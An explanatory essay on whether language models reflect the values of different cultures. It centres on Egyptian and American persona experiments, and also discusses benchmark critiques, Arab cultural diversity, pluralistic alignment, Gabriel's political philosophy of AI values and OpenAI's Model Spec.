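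Adding detail to the persona also weakened the national difference. In English, the movement fell from 96 percent when the persona gave only a country to 85 percent when it added gender and age. In Arabic, it fell from 81 to 57 percent. The personas in the 2024 experiment had six attributes, so if GPT-3.5 behaves like JEV, some of that detail may have weakened the difference the experiment was meant to detect. However, real Egyptians and Americans of the same age and class may also resemble each other more than their national averages do.

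Newer models still have this problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. It compares prompts that gave the user's country, assigned a persona from that country, or were written in the third person. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but not always toward the answers of people who live there.

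### Would Egyptian dialect work better?

AlKhamissi and colleagues predict that Egyptian dialect will work better than formal Arabic. This could be because dialect, unlike formal Arabic, marks the speaker as Egyptian. It may also draw on what the model learned from informal Egyptian writing.

The first would add little in their own set-up, because the persona already comes from Fayoum or Cairo, but it could matter more for an ordinary user who never mentions a country. The second depends on the training data, because a model that has seen little Egyptian text might repeat LLaMA-2-Chat's failure in Arabic.

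To test the prediction, a researcher could ask the same personas the same questions in both varieties, using a model whose developers disclose how much Egyptian text it was trained on. The JEV results suggest having several translators write the questions independently, since a change of wording could easily be mistaken for an effect of dialect. The researcher would also need to check that the model understands both versions equally well.

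### What twelve examples can do

A user can also show a model what good answers look like. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) used about 3,200 statements on everyday life in 13 Arab countries. Each statement had one correct ending and two wrong ones. They tested whether twelve examples from one country helped a model choose the right endings for the other countries. They either put the examples in the prompt or used a method called DITTO, which briefly trained the model to prefer the examples to its own answers.

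The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over the countries that supplied the examples. The last two models specialise in Arabic.

| Model | No examples | Examples in the prompt | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7 | 69.3 | 69.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 34.6 | 38.2 | 57.3 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.9 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| SILMA 9B | 70.8 | 71.3 | 71.9 |

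The Arabic models score far higher than Qwen2.5 without examples, which suggests a clear benefit from Arabic training data, but Qwen2.5 almost catches up when the prompt includes twelve. Twelve sentences can't cover the customs of 13 countries, so Qwen2.5 must have already learned much of this, even though its answers without examples didn't reflect it. A low score on a cultural test, including LLaMA-2-Chat's in Arabic, is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

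Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with culture. Almheiri and colleagues found that examples from Indonesia or the United States could help as much as Arab ones on the multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the models were partly learning how to do the task. Gemma-2 started close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. When the team instead measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending, average gains never exceeded about 3.5 points. Examples can also lower scores, as they did for ALLaM, which lost 15 points on average and 25 when the examples came from Egypt.

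The questions cover food, weddings, family customs and similar topics, and each has a right answer. Egyptians disagree about immigration, so whether examples would help a model predict their views on it is a separate question.

### What more balanced data would have to change

Prompting works only when someone does it, and people who ask a chatbot for advice seldom state their nationality, class and education first, so they get the model's default behavior. This is the best practical reason to look beyond prompts, and it is why Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, gave their models no cue except the language.

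The researchers asked each model, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies. A second model labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers compared the share in favour with the share among real survey respondents, then tested whether models with better scores on multilingual benchmarks matched people's values more closely. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better scores did match more closely in all four languages. The relationship was inconsistent for OpenAI's models and for OLMo, an open model family from the research institute AI2.

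In an earlier version of the study, which did not include OLMo, OpenAI's models fitted Dutch values less well as their Dutch improved. Five of the six models tested fitted American values better than local ones when they wrote in Dutch, three did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Dutch and Danish should be favourable cases for AlKhamissi's assumption that a language stands for a culture, since each is spoken mainly in one country. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill helps up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its fit with people's values better than its language skill did.

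These findings rule out the assumption that developers will solve the cultural problem simply by making models multilingual. They don't refute the case for balanced data, because a model's skill in a language is different from the amount of text in that language it was trained on. A model can get better at Dutch, for example, through translated exercises that contain nothing of what Dutch people think.

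The ten-model study poses a harder problem. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté included models from American, French and Chinese companies and found much the same profile in all of them. The models were neutral on most topics, progressive on some, such as social tolerance, and closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. If the language mix in pretraining decided a model's leanings, we would expect the Chinese models to stand out. Perhaps their developers also relied heavily on English text, or perhaps all these companies use post-training to make their models respond in similar ways. The companies disclose too little about their data to tell which.

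AlKhamissi and his co-authors also do not define "balanced", which the case for more balanced data needs. It could mean equal amounts of text per language, amounts in proportion to the number of speakers, or enough in each language to reach some standard. Apertus, the Swiss model that AlKhamissi helped to build, goes further toward balance than most models, but English still makes up the majority of its pretraining text. His part in the project does not show that he considers that mix balanced. A good Egyptian score for Apertus would not settle whether more balanced pretraining data helps, because post-training could also have contributed to the score.

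The later stages of training also need attention. Cohere (2026), an AI company that summarised the research on the "culture funnel" described in the previous section, concludes that making models more multilingual is not enough, and that developers also need data from more regions and must deliberately select cultural content. The Aya Dataset shows that this is possible. Volunteers in a multilingual community wrote its instructions, and 68 percent of its samples were cultural, far more than in the other instruction set the research examined. A developer who wanted a model to keep what it had learned about Egypt could start by asking Egyptians to write some of the instructions.

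## Whose values within a culture, and the debate on pluralism

The scores for Egypt and the United States average over people who often disagree. AlKhamissi and his co-authors expected the models to fit some of these people worse than others, because some groups are poorly represented online. Their example was a working-class person in Aswan, in the south of Egypt, compared with an upper-middle-class person in Cairo.

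### Which respondents the models match

AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged the soft scores over the four models, both prompt languages and both countries, then compared groups of respondents. The fit improved with social class and education. It was better for men than for women, and for older people than for younger ones. They conclude that the models reflect the views of marginalised people less well.

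Some groups are tiny, with 7 personas in the lower-education group and 6 in the under-20 group, so a few unusual people could change those results. The comparisons between middle and higher education and between men and women are more reliable because each of these groups has more than 100 personas. Only 3 Egyptian personas come from Aswan, too few to test the authors' example.

The age result doesn't fit the idea that models best match the people who write most online, since younger people generally use the internet more. The scoring may also explain part of the gaps by class and education. Because "don't know" answers earn no partial credit, a group that chose them more often would have lower soft scores even if the model predicted its other opinions equally well.

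If the class and education gaps are real, they complicate the case for adding more Arabic text. The Egyptians who write most of that text are probably better educated than average, so adding more of it could narrow the gap between the countries but widen the gap between classes. Anthropological prompting made GPT-3.5's fit with Egyptians more even across classes and education levels. But the lower-education group had only 7 people answering 30 questions, which gives at most 210 answers.

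### What the authors now think of such measurements

In 2024, the authors wrote that there is no single Egyptian archetype. The 2026 paper, *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, applies similar reasoning to the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to judge a model's grasp of culture. Mai AlKhamissi and colleagues sort these benchmarks by how they frame culture:

- **Knowledge:** culture is a body of facts and traditions, such as foods and holidays, that a model can recall.
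- **Preference:** culture is a set of shared moral, social or political attitudes, usually taken from surveys or pooled ratings.
- **Dynamics:** culture is something people do in a particular situation, through conversation, stories or displays of emotion.
- **Bias:** culture appears in the stereotypes a model repeats, and the purpose of the test is to reduce harm.

They find that most prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference, while anthropologists would put more weight on dynamics. They also identify six faults. The table gives an example of each fault and how many benchmarks they mark as having it.

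| Fault | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Data from mostly Western, urban internet users | Social Chemistry 101 relies on Reddit | 20 |
| Countries treated as cultures | CulturalAtlas assigns norms by country | 6 |
| A few annotators made to represent a group | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label | 16 |
| Moral judgment reduced to scales or yes/no answers | MoralBench treats ethics as consensus scores | 7 |
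| The majority's answer counted as correct | Social Chemistry 101 trains models on the most common answers | 6 |
| Questions stripped of their context | CulturalAtlas reduces culture to trivia | 4 |

These counts are rough. The authors refer to 20 benchmarks but list 21, and one of them, COCO-LM, seems from the title of the cited work to be a method for pretraining language models. They also criticise two benchmarks, BBQ and CASA, for lacking context, though their own table shows that neither has this fault. They say they aimed for interpretive depth over statistical coverage, so their argument depends more on the examples than on the totals.

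Their main recommendation is that social scientists help lead every stage of the work, from defining the problem to evaluating the model. They also want members of a community to help design the scenarios that test a model's knowledge of it, and they want researchers to keep disagreements between annotators as data. FLEAD, a system they praise, does this by modelling each annotator's perspective separately, which preserves minority views.

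The 2024 study isn't among the benchmarks they examine, but it has several of the same faults. It treats two countries as two cultures, turns opinions about freedom and religion into numbered options, and asks about them outside any real situation. It avoids some of the other faults because its human answers come from a survey sample instead of Reddit, and each respondent speaks only for themselves.

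The 2026 paper rejects the "flawed premise" behind anthropological prompting, the method developed in the 2024 project, but holds up that project as a model of collaboration between computer scientists and social scientists. These judgments are compatible if the authors still approve of how they worked together but now doubt the method they produced. The praise is somewhat generous, because it credits the project with "annotation protocols", while the 2024 paper describes little annotation beyond native speakers correcting the Arabic translations.

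The authors have therefore changed their standard of success more than their diagnosis. In 2024, they counted a closer match with survey answers as better cultural alignment. In 2026, they want models that "do not simply conform to survey-driven metrics of alignment" but engage with cultures as people live and dispute them. They don't withdraw the earlier results or the call for balanced data, and they still include preference among the framings that future benchmarks should combine. They acknowledge that they haven't studied whether better benchmarks lead to better products.

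### One Arab culture or many

A country may be too large a unit for describing a culture, yet developers of Arabic models often use a much larger one. In *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, Keleg (2025) argues against assuming that more than 420 million Arabic speakers share a single culture. People in the region disagree about whether they do. The article on Arabs in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, for example, links them to the Gulf and the Levant and leaves out Egypt and the rest of North Africa.

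Keleg criticises ACVA, a test of Arab culture that AceGPT's developers had GPT-3.5 write. The answer key marks the statement that men and women can sit together in cafes in Arab culture as false, though it is true in some Arab countries. It marks the statement that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their identity as true, which leaves out Arab Christians, among others. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention AceGPT's good results on this test when they introduce the model, but those results may partly reflect the model's agreement with GPT-3.5's generalisations about Arabs.

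People can make the same mistake. CIDAR, a set of instructions that Arabic speakers edited by hand, lists a jellabiya and ghutra (a robe and headscarf) as the correct men's clothing for a family gathering. Keleg notes that this suits only some Arab countries, mostly in the Gulf. So an Egyptian could get advice in fluent Arabic that fits Saudi Arabia better than Egypt.

Keleg recommends more diverse research teams and more inclusive training data, and also wants developers to find out what Arabic speakers use these models for and in which language. Many are bilingual and may prefer English or French for some purposes. Developers can't learn this from existing data. Only 14 of the 1,500 participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about model responses, described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab. The 2026 paper lists PRISM among the datasets that have made significant progress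 against Anglocentric bias, which may be true overall but is hardly true for Arabs.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. In the table, M is the model, x a question and y an answer. The last column applies each kind to a question from the Egyptian experiment, whether religious law should replace parties and elections.

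| Kind | Definition | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | M(x) = W(x), the set of all reasonable answers | Set out every reasonable position |
| Steerable | M(x, a) faithfully reflects a chosen perspective a | Answer as a particular person or group would |
| Distributional | M gives y as often as population G does | Say yes in 30 percent of its answers if 30 percent of people would |

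Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

Matching personas is closest to steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues list people from a shared culture among the perspectives a model might reflect, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism. The test is whether the model reflects the perspective faithfully. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model's answers change when it is given a perspective, that does not show it reflects the perspective faithfully.

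Six facts about a person don't determine an opinion, so it is hard to say what a faithful answer for a persona would be. Suppose 60 percent of the people who fit a persona favour gradual reform and 40 percent favour revolution. A model that always answers "reform" will match 60 percent of them, while a model that answers "revolution" 40 percent of the time will match only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model can therefore get a higher hard score, which counts exact matches, by ignoring the minority within each persona. Taking the most common of five sampled answers, as the 2024 study did, makes minority answers even rarer. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers instead.

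AlKhamissi and colleagues' proposed remedy, balanced pretraining data, fits distributional pluralism better than steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that pretraining on more text from a population could help a model match its spread of opinion, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting each continuation about as often as it occurs. AlKhamissi's causal explanation involving Arabic text is similar. But Sorensen and colleagues also found that post-training can undo the effect. They measured the distance between the distributions of models' and survey respondents' answers, where 0 means the distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the distance rose after post-training from 0.37 to 0.53 for American respondents and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japanese respondents. Balanced pretraining data would therefore probably not be enough to preserve a population's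 range of views after post-training.

### When the majority's view harms a minority

The main objection to using a population's values as a guide is that the majority may hold views that harm others in the same society. One of the 30 survey questions concerns having immigrants or foreign workers as neighbours. In a hypothetical country where 70 percent of people would rather not have such neighbours, a landlord might ask a chatbot whether to rent to a foreign worker. A distributionally pluralistic model would advise against it about seven times in ten. A model steered to the typical local view would always advise against it. An Overton model would present refusal as one reasonable option, since so many people agree with it.

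Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matching a population will repeat that population's common opinions even when they are harmful, and they allow developers to exclude some answers and perspectives. But they don't try to settle whose values a model should follow, so the grounds for excluding a popular view have to come from elsewhere.

Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, looks for those grounds in political philosophy. He argues that inferring values from large amounts of human data can't solve the problem by itself, because people can be mistaken about what is right. People also adapt to hardship. Someone who has had few opportunities may ask for little, so a model that matches her answers perfectly may reproduce her low expectations. This matters for AlKhamissi's concern with marginalised respondents, because matching their answers more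 closely doesn't necessarily serve them better.

Gabriel doesn't think developers should pick the true moral theory and build it in. Reasonable people would still disagree, and a powerful technology built on one doctrine would impose it on the rest. He looks instead for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and considers several ways to find them:

- **Overlapping consensus:** people endorse the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are his main example, with support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.
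- **The veil of ignorance:** people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. This thought experiment comes from the philosopher John Rawls.
- **Social choice:** people combine their views by a fair procedure, such as voting. He notes that no procedure for combining individual rankings satisfies every mild condition of reasonableness, and that someone must still decide who gets a vote.

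On any of these approaches, the landlord's neighbours don't have the final say. Someone choosing behind the veil, for example, would have to consider that they might be the foreign worker. Gabriel says developers may need to build in constraints against practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life, even if a society widely supports those practices. He writes that denying this would be "a naive form of cultural relativism".

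AlKhamissi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a prompt that names cultural relativism and states that "there is no hierarchy of culture". This is sensible advice for predicting someone else's answer, since a person who looks down on a culture will probably misunderstand it. But if a model followed the same principle when giving advice, it could have no basis for objecting to a harmful custom. The researchers use the principle only for prediction, so the prompt doesn't show that they would accept it as a rule for action. Relativism also wouldn't settle the landlord's case, because the landlord and the foreign worker's local supporters may belong to the same culture, and refusing to rank cultures wouldn't determine which of them is right.

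The nearest reply to the objection in either paper is the 2026 argument against treating majority votes as ground truth. Mai AlKhamissi and colleagues say that disagreement is a basic feature of cultural life and that pooling people's judgments can hide the views of those with less power. They want communities to identify which disagreements matter. This undermines the assumption that the majority speaks for the whole culture, but it is advice about how to record opinions, not about what a model should tell the landlord.

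Their bias framing goes a little further, because a test meant to reduce harm implies that some outputs are bad however many people agree with them. A thorough relativist could not accept that. The authors don't explain what to do when such a test conflicts with a population's preferences. They could adopt Gabriel's answer without contradicting themselves, using cultural data to help a model understand people and independent principles to limit what it does for them.

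But those limits may also reflect one culture's outlook. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. Companies had written the largest share of them, and Africa and other regions were underrepresented. He concludes that talk of a global consensus on AI may be premature. Before accepting the limits as universal, an Egyptian could reasonably ask who had agreed to them.

### Speaking a user's language without sharing their opinions

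Adapting to users can also cause problems when no minority is at risk. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, focus mainly on language, such as vocabulary, grammar and accent. They expect adaptation to make communication easier, especially for older people and second-language speakers, who may process unfamiliar speech more slowly. But they worry that people may in turn drift toward the model's averaged style and lose some of their linguistic diversity.

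A model that adapts to people's values may amplify biases and create echo chambers in which users hear only their own views. Knoeferle and colleagues summarise the 2024 findings on class, education, sex and age as evidence that models reflect some groups poorly, though they wrongly say that AlKhamissi's team pretrained the models. Reflecting those groups better could create an echo chamber if a developer then used the improved personas to decide what to tell each user. For example, a working-class man in Aswan would hear the opinions typical of working-class men there, whether or not he shared them.

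Knoeferle and colleagues suggest letting users choose, for example between a sparring partner and an ally in political discussions. A model could speak Egyptian dialect and understand local customs in either role. This separates knowledge of a language and its customs from political opinions, which AlKhamissi's use of language as a proxy for culture tends to join. A user who writes in Arabic may want help in Arabic without the opinions most common among Arabic speakers.

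### Values written down by a developer

Some model developers write a document stating the values they want and train their models to follow it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, application developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to OpenAI's boundaries and the developers' directions.

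This provides a procedure for the landlord's case, which AlKhamissi's papers lack. The landlord's wishes count, but so does foreseeable harm to others, and OpenAI sets the firm boundaries. By Gabriel's standards, the weakness is that one company wrote the rules for people in many countries, who may not see its choices as fair.

Models still need cultural knowledge under the Model Spec. They are supposed to follow relevant social norms by default, and a model can't do that in Cairo without knowing what the norms are there and who disputes them. AlKhamissi's research is directly relevant to this problem. His preferred remedy also requires a centralized decision, since a developer has to choose how much Arabic text to include in pretraining. Many developers don't disclose that choice, whereas anyone can read the Model Spec and object to it.
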